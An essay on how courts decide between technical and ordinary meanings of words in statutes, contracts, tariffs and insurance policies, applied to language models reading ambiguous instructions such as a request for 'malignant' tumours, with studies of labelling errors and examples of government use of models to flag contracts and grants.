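A judge who chooses the ordinary sense must still decide what it is, since it depends on context. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court decided that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a theft law that listed cars, trucks and motorcycles before "any other self-propelled vehicle", although many dictionary definitions of "vehicle" would include one. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse's *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (2022) tested rules for interpreting wording like this on 4,500 Americans and a sample of law students. According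 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), laypeople use the items in a list to narrow the general word that follows, even though nobody has taught them the rule.

### Do people expect legal words to be ordinary?

The usual justification for the presumption is notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires of them. Gries and Slocum (2017) argue in *Ordinary Meaning and Corpus Linguistics* that notice requires legal language to match non-legal language unless there is a reason for it to differ. This argument relies on the assumption that readers take the words of a law in their everyday sense.

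Tobia, Slocum and Nourse tested that assumption in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, which reports five studies with 4,365 participants in total. In the first, people believed that legal experts know what legal terms mean and deferred to their interpretations. In the second, they also deferred to experts on technical meanings. The third found that people can defer in this way and still be competent in the language. The fourth tested the presumption itself, and the fifth asked how people learn about the law. Participants considered both whether a term appeared in a law and whether it was an ordinary word or a legal one. They regularly took terms in laws to have technical legal meanings.

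Tobia and colleagues conclude that a judge who wants to be faithful to ordinary people can't simply presume ordinary meanings. That seems right, and it fits the earlier water experiments, in which the setting of a rule changed what people counted as water. Their findings are also some of the best evidence for semantic deference among laypeople, because many of these readers seem to have let a specialist group settle what a word meant. But the effect was clearest for *legal* meanings, and a reader who expects "tribunal" to have its legal meaning may not expect "fruit" in a tax law to have its botanical one.

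People who expect a term to have a technical meaning may also not know what that meaning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment about a doctor who falsely tells a patient that his insurance will pay for an operation he would otherwise refuse. On the standard legal view, a lie about something so important to the patient invalidates his consent, yet 66% of participants said that he had consented. In other experiments, people gave the same punishment for harm done knowingly and harm done recklessly, even with the legal definitions of both in front of them. Such readers can tell from a technical term that they need to look something up, but they still don't know what the law forbids, so the argument from notice keeps some of its force.

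McGinnis and Rappaport reach the opposite conclusion from the argument from notice, at least for the US Constitution, which they think was written in the language of the law. Their example is "unusual" in the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. An ordinary dictionary leaves the word unclear, but lawyers of the time used it for what went against long-settled practice. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum holds that the Constitution was addressed to the lay public and should have its lay meaning. McGinnis and Rappaport reply that it was also addressed to the officials who had to carry it out, and that they needed precision, whereas voters needed only a general understanding because their part was to elect the people who would ratify it. This reply is convincing for a text that mainly directs officials, but less so for a criminal law, because someone deciding whether an act is legal needs more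 than a general understanding.

### Contracts between people in a trade

A contract binds only its parties, so a court can ask what those particular people had reason to understand. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published by the American Law Institute in 1981, is the standard summary of the American rules. Under section 202, a court gives words their generally prevailing meaning unless the parties have shown a different intention. It gives technical terms their technical meaning when the parties use them in a transaction within the relevant field.

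Section 222 covers *trade usage*, a practice that people in a place or trade observe so regularly that a party may fairly expect it to apply to the agreement. The usage helps determine what the contract means if both parties work in the trade, or if they know or have reason to know of the usage. Whether a usage exists is a question of fact, so each side can call witnesses.

Trade usage can override even a number. In *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co.* (1932), the parties had agreed on a lower price for horse meat scraps with less than 50% protein. Some of the scraps contained between 49.5% and 50%, and the buyer paid the lower price for them. The seller said that everyone in the business treated 49.5% as 50%. Both companies were in the business, and the Oregon Supreme Court held that the seller was entitled to prove the usage.

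Under these rules, the hospital would probably win against a company that specialises in coding pathology reports, because "malignant" is a technical term in that field and the company can be expected to know how pathologists use it. Against a general typing agency, the hospital would have to argue that the agency should have known the technical meaning, perhaps because the records themselves classified the tumours.

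### "What is chicken?"

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960) concerned a dispute in which one party was new to the trade. A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken from a New York company in two sizes, 1½ to 2 pounds and 2½ to 3 pounds. The larger birds were old hens, fit for stewing. The buyer sued, arguing that "chicken" in the trade meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. The seller argued that it meant any chicken that met the contract's terms on weight and quality.

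Judge Henry Friendly began with the dictionary, which supported both sides, and then considered how the trade used the word. The seller had only just entered the poultry business. Friendly held that a newcomer is bound by a trade's usage only if it knew of the usage, or if the usage is so well established and widely known that a court can presume it knew. Nothing showed that this seller knew, so the buyer had to prove that the usage was established and known widely enough to presume it.

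The buyer's evidence was not strong enough. One of its witnesses said he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own orders he was careful to write "broiler". A witness for the seller, who ran a processing plant, said that "chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey". Other evidence favoured the seller too. The contract referred to government grading, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing hens as a class of chicken. The price for the larger birds was 33 cents a pound when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the buyer could hardly have expected the seller to supply broilers at a loss.

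The buyer also argued that because birds under two pounds are always young, "chicken" must mean young birds in both sizes. Friendly wasn't persuaded, reasoning that an order for apples in two sizes could be filled with a different variety for each size, even if only one variety came in both.

Friendly ruled against the buyer because it had not proved the narrower sense. The sense that prevailed was the layperson's, but it was also the one in the government's regulations, and some of the trade used it too, so the ruling did not simply favour lay usage over expert usage. The buyer failed because specialists used the word in more than one way and the contract didn't specify which sense applied. An assistant can face the same problem when a chemist asks for "water".

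### Reading an insurance policy as its buyer would

When courts interpret an insurance policy, they often don't treat the industry's meaning of a term as decisive. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts in a Large Language Model World* (2026), a Colorado Lawyer article mainly about judges consulting chatbots, describes the rule in Colorado, where courts read a policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would, rather than as an expert in insurance contracts would. If the wording is ambiguous, they usually decide in favour of the policyholder.

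Most policyholders buy a standard form written by the insurer and can't bargain over what "landscaping" covers. The insurer can easily prevent a misunderstanding by defining the word or choosing a plainer one, but a customer who doesn't know that a word has a special sense has no reason to ask about it. Colorado courts therefore hold that insurers have a duty to write the critical parts of a policy in plain English.

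An insurer might object that it set the premium using the technical sense, so a wider reading gives this customer extra cover that other customers will later pay for. This objection has some force, but it is strongest when the insurer had no practical way to make its meaning clear, which is rare.

The rule has limits, because a lay reading is useful only when laypeople understand the term. Courts apply the definitions that a policy contains, and they sometimes hear outside evidence about specialised terms. In 1994 a Colorado court had to interpret "allocated loss adjustment expense", an industry phrase that few laypeople would know. Colorado Lawyer reports that the court found it ambiguous and allowed evidence of what the parties had understood by it.

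### The tomato and the customs test

A term in tariff law can have a scientific, a commercial and an ordinary sense. American judges rejected the scientific sense early. In an 1824 case about imported tea, Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress "did not suppose our merchants to be naturalists, or geologists, or botanists". Merchants had to describe goods and pay duty on them, so their specialist meaning was the one that mattered.

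Courts presume that a term's trade meaning is the same as its common meaning. Anyone who argues otherwise must prove that the trade meaning was definite, uniform and general when Congress passed the law. This means that traders were clear about what the term covered, all used it in the same way, and did so across the country. If importers in New York all called something a fruit while those in San Francisco all called it a vegetable, each group's usage would be definite but not general, so the court would use the common meaning.

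This rule for tariffs is much stricter than the rule for contracts, where regular observance is enough. The difference makes sense because the two parties to a contract may both know a local custom, but a tariff applies at every port, and importers of the same goods should pay the same duty wherever they land them.

*Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables, illustrates the procedure. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. John Nix and his family imported tomatoes from the West Indies in the spring of 1886, paid the duty under protest, and sued Edward Hedden, who collected customs at the port of New York. Justice Horace Gray described the trial in his opinion.

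The importers' lawyer read dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables", then asked two witnesses who had each sold both for thirty years whether the words had any special meaning in the trade. One said they didn't. The other said the definitions were correct as far as they went, and that the trade applied "fruit" only to plants, or parts of plants, that contain the seeds. Hedden's lawyer then read the entries for peas, aubergines, cucumbers, squashes and peppers, which people call vegetables even though they all contain seeds. The importers' lawyer responded by reading the entries for potatoes, turnips, cabbages and carrots.

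Gray understood the witnesses to say that neither word had a special meaning in the trade, so he applied the ordinary meaning. This is a slightly generous reading of the second man's muddled answer. But that answer wouldn't have helped the importers much, because even if every fruit contains seeds, it doesn't follow that everything containing seeds is a fruit.

In *Nix v. Hedden*, the US Supreme Court accepted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine. But buyers and sellers called tomatoes vegetables, because people eat them with the main part of dinner and not, like most fruit, as dessert. The justices relied on their own knowledge of English to find this ordinary meaning and used dictionaries only as aids to memory. They also cited an earlier case in which the court had refused, on similar grounds, to class beans as seeds.

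The result seems right for a tax on food, but the method is open to criticism because the nine judges relied on their own sense of English, and nine people are a small sample. This hardly mattered for tomatoes, but it would matter more for a word that people understand differently.

### The whale in the Mayor's Court

Seventy-five years earlier, a New York jury had chosen between the same three senses without a settled test. A state law of 1818 required inspectors to check casks of "fish oil". Samuel Judd had three uninspected casks of sperm whale oil, and an inspector, James Maurice, sued him for $75 in penalties. The dispute in *Maurice v. Judd* was over whether whale oil is fish oil.

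Judd's best-known witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, the leading naturalist in the city, who testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Judd also argued that people in the oil business distinguished fish oil from whale oil, and that a customer who ordered one would not have expected the other. Maurice's lawyers replied that the legislature had written in ordinary English, in which a whale was a fish.

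The jury took about fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure whether these jurors thought the naturalist's sense of "fish" was irrelevant to an inspection law or didn't believe him. In the first case, a juror could accept everything Mitchill said about lungs and warm blood and still think that the legislature had used "fish" for anything fish-shaped that swims in the sea.

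Judd's argument from commerce was better than his argument from zoology. The law regulated a trade, and dealers had to know which casks to submit. If a court today found that dealers across New York consistently distinguished whale oil from fish oil, it would have good reason to follow their usage. The legislature seems to have accepted this argument, since it amended the law the following year to exclude whale oil.

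### What decides the choice

The decisions depend on a few facts about the text and its readers. The table shows these facts for the three cases and for a typical insurance policy.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who had to follow or rely on it | Specialist usage | Sense that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil law | State legislature | Oil dealers and inspectors | Naturalists and dealers both excluded whales | Ordinary |
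| Tariff Act | Congress | Importers and customs officers | No special trade meaning proved | Ordinary |
| Chicken contract | Two companies | The same companies, one new to the trade | Divided | The broader sense |
| Insurance policy | Insurer alone | Policyholder | Known mainly to the insurer | Usually the layperson's |

Courts are usually more willing to adopt a technical sense when the writer and the reader share a trade, as the companies in the horse meat case did. When only the writer belongs to the trade, the technical sense needs a definition or some other clear signal. Courts read insurance policies as customers would, for example, even though the insurers who wrote them are experts. The case for a technical sense is also weak when only the reader belongs to the trade, because a layperson who writes "fruit" to a botanist probably doesn't mean to include tomatoes.

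Uniformity matters because a court can't adopt "the trade's meaning" if the trade has several. The pathologists' sense of "malignant tumour" would probably meet the customs standard for clearly invasive cancers, on which pathologists nearly always agree, but it might well fail for the breast condition DCIS. "Creditworthy" would be less likely to meet it, since lenders don't all predict the same thing.

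None of these facts concerns who knows most about the subject. Mitchill knew more about whales than anyone else in the courtroom, and the Supreme Court didn't question the botany of tomatoes. In both cases, a decision-maker could accept the experts' facts (epistemic deference) without adopting their use of the word (semantic deference).

It is uncertain how far these rules determine what judges do. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, discusses the old question of whether judges who cite dictionaries and rules of interpretation are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or justifying a result they already prefer. Tobia and colleagues examined more than 500 Supreme Court opinions that cite a legal dictionary and found that judges regularly use technical definitions while claiming to look for ordinary meaning. The rules may therefore be more useful as a list of things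 to consider than as a description of how courts decide.

### Where a court differs from a model

A court rules after something has gone wrong. By the time Friendly ruled, the chickens had been delivered, and it was too late for the parties to clarify their 1957 order. But both sides in a lawsuit have had months to collect evidence, and each has a lawyer to argue for its reading. A model typically gets one person's instruction, with nobody to argue for the rival sense, and acts on it within seconds. However, it may be able to ask what the person meant in time to prevent a mistake.

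A court also has to reach a result when neither reading is clearly better, and it uses the burden of proof to do so. The Swiss company had that burden because it had sued, so it lost. Friendly later suggested that the case might have been better decided by finding that the two companies had never agreed on a meaning. The buyer would still have borne the loss, because the seller had reasonably acted on its own understanding. That is a sensible way to allocate a loss, but it doesn't help a seller decide which birds to ship. A model can do more than pick one reading. It could, for instance, list the doubtful tumours separately.

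Some of the rules serve purposes that make little sense for instructions. Courts read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer to protect the weaker party and to encourage insurers to write more clearly. A model that read an ambiguous request against the person who wrote it would be unhelpful. Judges also give little weight to a legislature's private intentions, because people can't be expected to obey what they couldn't have discovered. But if a nurse asks for a list of patients and the model has good evidence that she meant "deadly", it has no reason to use the meaning a stranger would have given her words, unless other people are also relying on them.

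The newcomer's defence doesn't apply to language models either. The New York company could say it had only just started selling poultry. A developer could hardly say the same of a model trained on pathology reports, credit agreements and poultry price lists, which has had the chance to learn nearly every trade's usage. But the person who wrote the instruction may be a newcomer, and often the only evidence of that is the instruction itself.

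## What harm follows when an instruction and a model use different senses?

If the instruction is the only evidence of what its author means by a word, a model will sometimes choose the wrong sense. Who gets hurt depends on the kind of mistake.

A model may read an expert's word in its ordinary sense. For example, an oncologist might ask for a list of malignant tumours, meaning those that invade nearby tissue, and the model might list only those likely to kill. The list would leave out a small cancer on a woman's nose that is invasive but unlikely to kill her, and it could go untreated and keep growing into her face.

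A model may also read a layperson's word in its expert sense. Someone planning hospice beds might ask a model which patients have malignant tumours, meaning those who will probably die. If the model uses the pathologists' definition, it leaves out the man with the benign tumour on his brainstem, who may need a bed, and includes the woman with the malignant one, who doesn't.

Using an outdated expert sense is a subtler mistake, because the sense was once correct. Before 2016, most pathology reports called the thyroid tumour now called NIFTP a carcinoma. A model that learned from those reports might still call it one, and a patient could then have the unnecessary surgery that the renaming was meant to prevent. This danger is an inference from the term's history, not an observed case.

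Finally, a model may switch senses partway through a task. It might sort the first 500 records by whether the tumour invades and then, after a run of notes about dying patients, sort the rest by prognosis. Someone who discovers this would have to recheck every record, whereas if the model had used one wrong sense throughout, they could work out which ones to recheck.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) provides the nearest evidence for such a change. The study asked a model 1,664 questions about patients' records in two wordings with the same meaning. In 16 cases, about 1%, one answer was right and the other contained a clinically significant error. The model may have misread the record in those cases, so they don't show that it changed the sense of a word.

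### A thousand pathology reports

Researchers already use language models to sort pathology reports. Helder, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of keratinocyte cancers in pathology reports using large language models*, fine-tuned a small open model on Australian reports of skin lesions. The model's F1 score was above 0.90 for each of the four diagnoses they cared about most, and between 0.73 and 0.86 on reports from a separate group of transplant patients. One of the four, intraepidermal carcinoma, has not grown beyond the outer layer of the skin, so, as with the breast condition DCIS, it is unclear whether it belongs on a list of malignant tumours.

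Suppose a hospital gives a model 1,000 pathology reports, each about one tumour, and asks for the malignant ones. By the expert standard, 100 are malignant. Another 60 are borderline, meaning they have some worrying features but don't meet the standard, and 840 are clearly benign. The model uses a looser sense, roughly "looks dangerous". It lists 90 of the malignant tumours, 40 of the borderline and none of the benign.

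Recall is the share of the malignant tumours that the model found, and precision is the share of its list that is really malignant:

recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = 90 / (90 + 40) ≈ 69%

The model has made 50 mistakes in 1,000 reports, so its accuracy is 95%.

The harm depends on how the list is used. If a pathologist reviews every report on it, she spends a few hours removing the 40 borderline cases. Most of the harm then comes from the ten missed cancers, because nobody rereads a report that isn't on the list. If patients on the list instead go straight to surgery, 40 people have an operation they didn't need.

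To compare the two uses, suppose that a missed cancer causes 100 units of harm, an unnecessary operation 50 and an unnecessary review 1. The table adds a second model, which uses a stricter sense and lists 80 malignant tumours and 5 borderline ones.

| Model's sense | Cancers missed | Borderline tumours listed | Harm if the list triggers review | Harm if it triggers surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
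| Looser | 10 | 40 | 1,040 | 3,000 |
| Stricter | 20 | 5 | 2,005 | 2,250 |

The looser sense does about half as much harm as the stricter one when a pathologist checks the list, but a third more harm than the stricter one when nobody does. A model given only the instruction, without information about how the hospital will use the list, can't determine which sense would do less harm.

Running the model several times and taking the majority answer helps with random errors. If a model has a one in five chance of misjudging a report each time, independently, the majority of five runs will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But the model lists the 40 borderline tumours because they fit the sense it is using. As long as it keeps that sense, it will list them on every run, and users may mistake the agreement between runs for evidence that the list is correct.

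Wu and Xiao found such errors when they asked models about documents that give words special meanings, without showing the models the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash first got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When they asked each question ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them. Majority voting left 65% of the errors on redefined common words uncorrected, compared with 43% for words used in their usual meaning. The model's stated confidence did not help with the redefined words either.

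Asking a different model might not help much. DeepSeek also got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Having DeepSeek explain the word first did not help much either. Its explanations corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct answers wrong, whereas the source's definition corrected 209 and made 6 wrong.

These were mostly model-drafted questions about an invented vocabulary whose private definitions no reader could have known. The pathologists' sense of "malignant" is public, and a model has probably seen it many times, so it may well make fewer persistent mistakes about that word. Still, the experiment shows that a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that it has the right sense.

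### When patients misread their doctors

People also confuse technical and ordinary senses. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* by surveying 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. For most of the phrases below, respondents said whether the news was good or bad, or picked a meaning from a list. For "occult infection", they had to explain the phrase in their own words.

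| Phrase | What the doctor means | Share who understood |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | No cancer found | 96% |
| The tumour is "progressing" | It is getting worse | 79% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neurological exam is "grossly intact" | Broadly normal, good news | 41% |
| X-ray findings are "quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
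| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

In the survey, more people thought an occult infection had something to do with a curse than knew it was a hidden one. Only 9% knew what "febrile" means, but that word is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. People can ask about a word they don't know, but hardly anyone would think to ask what "impressive" means. Similarly, *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon* notes that patients misunderstand words like "benign" and "fracture" even when they say they know them.

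Experts may not realise that they need to explain their terms. In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, fewer than 40% of patients understood common abbreviations such as "MI" (heart attack), far fewer than clinicians had expected.

Consolandi, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The TouCAN Codebook*, looked for misunderstandings in 32 transcripts of Italian doctors talking to people with pancreatic cancer. They found 48, of which 16 involved a word with one sense in medicine and another in everyday life. One patient took "lesion" to mean an open wound, when the doctor meant a tumour. In another consultation, the doctor asked about allergies, meaning drug allergies, and the patient's partner mentioned seasonal ones.

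The speakers cleared up all 16 misunderstandings, but the researchers could count only those that left a trace in the transcript. They would have missed a patient who went home still thinking she had a wound and said nothing to reveal it.

These are all human errors. They show that words with two senses regularly mislead competent speakers, but not how often models make the same mistake. Gotlieb and colleagues also measured only what people understood. It is reasonable to think that some patients come to harm by misreading bad news as good, but the survey didn't observe this.

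### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers often use a model's labels to compare groups. If the model and the researchers use a term in different senses, the labels can show a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hospitals each have 1,000 reports and 100 malignant tumours, but hospital A has 15 borderline tumours and hospital B has 90. The model from the earlier example, which lists nine in ten malignant tumours and two in three borderline ones, would list 100 tumours at A and 150 at B. This difference would be highly significant on a standard test (p < 0.001), and adding more reports would make the false conclusion look more secure.

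In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each model's. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

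The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. These rates give equal weight to cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they didn't. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where they did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

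Accurate labels didn't guarantee sound conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the results were also worse than the same number of random errors would have produced, as expected when errors cluster in particular kinds of text.

Baumann and colleagues varied the model and the wording of the prompt, not the sense of a word, so their study doesn't show that sense errors caused any of this. They also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which are probably the ones where a difference of sense matters most. They count a conclusion as wrong whenever the labels move a result across the threshold for statistical significance, even if the result was already close to it. Their models are from the GPT-4o era, so the rates for current models may be lower.

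The same freedom can be abused. A researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. Someone could presumably also make hospital B look worse by choosing a convenient sense of "malignant".

### Reported cases

In one case, models seem to have given a technical term its everyday sense. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) asked models to check medical papers against CONSORT, guidelines on what a report of a randomised trial must include. One item covers changes to the trial's methods, and when a paper mentioned no changes, the models often marked it "not applicable". In everyday English, that label fits a trial that changed nothing. Under CONSORT the right label is "non-compliant", because failing to mention changes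 is itself a reporting fault.

The models also counted descriptions of how a trial generated its random sequence as evidence of "allocation concealment". That term means hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients, so that they can't steer a patient into a particular group. A journal relying on such a check could publish trials with an undetected flaw. This harm is a prediction, since the study was a test and no journal acted on its results.

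In 2025, a model's labels fed into decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, wrote a program to find contracts to cancel. According to ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the code, he told a model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged internet services for the department's offices and the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A nurse would surely count maintaining those lifts as supporting patient care.

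A difference of sense is only part of the explanation. The instructions gave some detail about direct patient care but left much of it vague, and the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged the ceiling lift contract despite having failed to extract any details from it.

Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review". If so, the model's list only selected contracts for review. But many people at the department said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The program flagged a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device, and that contract was later cancelled. If reviewers merely approve what is on a list, the list does the same harm as one that triggers action directly.

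The best-documented losses come from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that officials used ChatGPT to pick out grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The projects that officials labelled as DEI using ChatGPT included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. Court documents described in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) show that ChatGPT also flagged a museum's new heating and ventilation system.

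The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in these classifications. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", and ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The harm was real, but the case is doubtful evidence about expert senses, because no specialist community has settled what "DEI" applies to, and officials who wanted to cut spending may have been content with a very broad reading.

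For lending, the argument rests on how definitions of "creditworthy" differ. Suppose a bank covered by the European Union's mortgage rules asks a model for its creditworthy applicants, and the model takes the word to mean "safe to lend to". The model might include a man with no income and a £300,000 house, who could lose his home if he failed to repay.

### Why these mistakes are hard to notice

A mismatch in sense is harder to notice than a misspelt name or an impossible date, because a list headed "malignant tumours" looks right whichever sense of "malignant" the model used. Each reader assumes the word means what she would have meant by it, so an oncologist sees a list of invasive tumours and a hospice planner sees a list of dying patients.

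Even the text around a term may not reveal that a model has misread it. Wu and Xiao's contract limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered a question about whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. Someone who checked its answer against the reporting clause alone would have found nothing wrong. Many systems show a model only a few passages from a long document, and in Wu and Xiao's tests those passages included the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

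In conversation, people can catch such mistakes. The doctor who asked about allergies learned from the next remark that the partner had taken the word too broadly. A model that returns only a list of names gives the reader no such clue. It could explain its choices, but a reader would accept "included because the tumour is malignant" whichever sense they had in mind.

Spot checks can miss the problem too. In the pathology example, the model got 95% of the 1,000 reports right, so a manager who checks ten of them against the expert standard has about a 60% chance of finding no mistake. If she checks only the list, she won't see the ten missed cancers. If she shares the model's looser sense of "malignant", she could read all 130 reports on the list and agree that each one belongs there.

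## Should the expert sense be the default for instructions?

Checking every answer for a wrong sense is expensive, so it matters which sense a model uses when nobody has specified one. The argument for making the expert sense the default has three premises:

1. People who put a technical word in an instruction usually intend it as the relevant experts use it.
2. A faithful assistant follows the meaning that the author intended.
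3. The model can identify that meaning.

If all three are true, a model that reads technical words in the expert sense will usually do what its author asked.

### Do authors mean what the experts mean?

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a technical word. If a word is technical only when somebody is using it technically, the premise is true but useless, because the model would have to know which sense was meant before it could apply the default. If any word with an expert sense counts as technical, the premise is probably false. "Fruit", "mass" and "significant" have expert senses, but a sales manager who asks for significant changes since last month is rarely asking about statistical significance.

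The premise that users intend the expert sense is most plausible for words that have no separate everyday meaning, such as "sarcoidosis", and for words like "malignant" when the request shows that the user works in the field. Tobia and colleagues' legal experiments give it some wider support, since participants regularly took terms in laws to have technical meanings. But they were reading laws, and someone writing a quick request to a chatbot may not intend a technical meaning.

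The hospice planner who asks for patients with malignant tumours wants the patients who will probably die, so she seems to intend the ordinary sense. A defender of the default can answer, following Burge, that she means whatever doctors mean by "malignant" and is mistaken about what that is. If she were willing to accept correction, that would be evidence for this.

The planner probably would accept correction, but correcting an instruction has a different effect from correcting a statement. Burge's patient gave up his claim when the doctor corrected him. If someone tells the planner that "malignant" doesn't mean deadly, she will still want beds for dying patients, and will ask for those patients instead. So even if Burge is right about what her word meant, a model that used the expert sense would have given her the wrong list.

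### What should the model be faithful to?

The planner intended both to use "malignant" correctly and to get a list of dying patients. Because of her mistake, no list can satisfy both intentions, and the second premise doesn't determine which one a faithful assistant should follow. There are four main positions on what a model should follow instead of simply "the intended meaning".

One option is to follow the author's intention, meaning the result she had in mind when she chose the word. This suits a private request, because nobody else relies on the wording. But the model may have only a sentence from which to work out what she wanted.

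Ordinary meaning suits an instruction that many people have to follow. Suppose a patients' forum forbids medical advice and has a model remove posts that break the rule. Members need to predict what the model will remove, and few of them know how a medical regulator defines medical advice. The objection that the readers are laypeople succeeds here, but it has less force when laypeople read only the model's answer, not the instruction. If a hospital asks a model to write to everyone with a malignant tumour, the model can select the patients by the pathologists' criterion and then explain "malignant" in the letter or leave the word out.

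Using the expert meaning of a term gives the model a public standard, so a second person can check its work and two hospitals can compare their lists. But the model has to pick the relevant experts, and they may not be the most scientific ones.

The fourth position, purpose, can require a sense that is neither the layperson's nor the expert's. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a hospital's "malignant tumours" with the figures of a cancer registry that doesn't count the most common skin cancers. She needs the invasive tumours that the registry would have counted. But a model may follow a purpose it has only guessed at. It might shorten the hospice planner's list, for example, because it assumes she wants to save money.

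For most requests, the author's intention looks like the right target, and the other three are mainly evidence of it. A pathologist's job is evidence that she uses "malignant" as pathologists do, and a request about hospice beds is evidence that its author doesn't. The main exception is an instruction that other people rely on, where what they could have understood also matters. On this view, the expert default is a rule of thumb for guessing what somebody wants, and it doesn't require that experts have the authority to decide what the word means.

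### Can the model identify the intended sense?

The third premise requires the model to be able to notice that a word has more than one sense, work out which one the author wants, and know where the experts currently draw the boundary.

In Keng and Sun's tests, the general model tended to miss jargon, while the medically trained model tended to mistake everyday words for jargon. Working out what an instruction's writer wants is harder to test, because researchers need to know what the writer wanted before they can score the model.

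Knowing the boundary is easiest when experts agree and the standard is stable. A model that knows the invasion criterion can classify an ordinary skin cancer, but it can't use that criterion to work out which thyroid classification a hospital was using in 2019. It also can't find a single expert answer about the breast condition DCIS if pathologists would give two. The third premise is therefore fairly safe for a word's central cases and much less safe near its edges, where the choice of definition matters most.

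### When the likelier sense is the worse choice

Even if all three premises were true, the expert sense might not be the best default, because one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the author wants the expert sense. Let *a* be the harm if she wants the expert sense and the model uses the ordinary one, and let *b* be the harm if she wants the ordinary sense and the model uses the expert one. The expert sense has the lower expected harm only if

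p × a > (1 − p) × b

Suppose that *p* is 0.8, *a* is 10 and *b* is 60. The expected harm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the ordinary sense and 0.2 × 60 = 12 for the expert sense. The ordinary sense is therefore the better choice, although the author is four times as likely to want the expert one. At this value of *p*, the expert sense is better only if *b* is less than four times *a*.

These numbers are invented, and a model will rarely know the real ones. But they show that being usually right isn't enough to justify a default when the less common mistake could leave someone without treatment.

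### What developers tell their models

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain how Claude should interpret the ethical terms in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. When they use an ethical term without further explanation, they "generally mean for it to signify whatever it normally does" in that context. They don't think Claude has to define "goodness" or "virtue" before it can act well, any more than people do.

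This is close to the ordinary-meaning position. The standard is how people as a whole use such words and argue about them, so moral philosophers contribute to it but don't settle it.

Askell and colleagues, by contrast, give "broadly safe" their own definition. A broadly safe model doesn't undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current period of its development. Refusing a request for medical information has little to do with oversight, though someone who relied on the everyday sense of "safe" might think that refusing anything that sounds risky makes a model safer. Elsewhere in the document, they use the word in its everyday sense when they reject the idea that being unhelpful is automatically "safe". Claude has to keep the two senses apart, a kind of task that small models did badly at in the codebook experiments.

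The document's guidance on user requests is more general. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also respect what the document calls background desiderata, which are standards people expect an answer to meet but might not think to mention. The document's example is a programmer who wants Claude to keep using the language she is working in. Using "malignant" in the medical sense is plausibly another such standard for an oncologist, who would hardly think to specify it.

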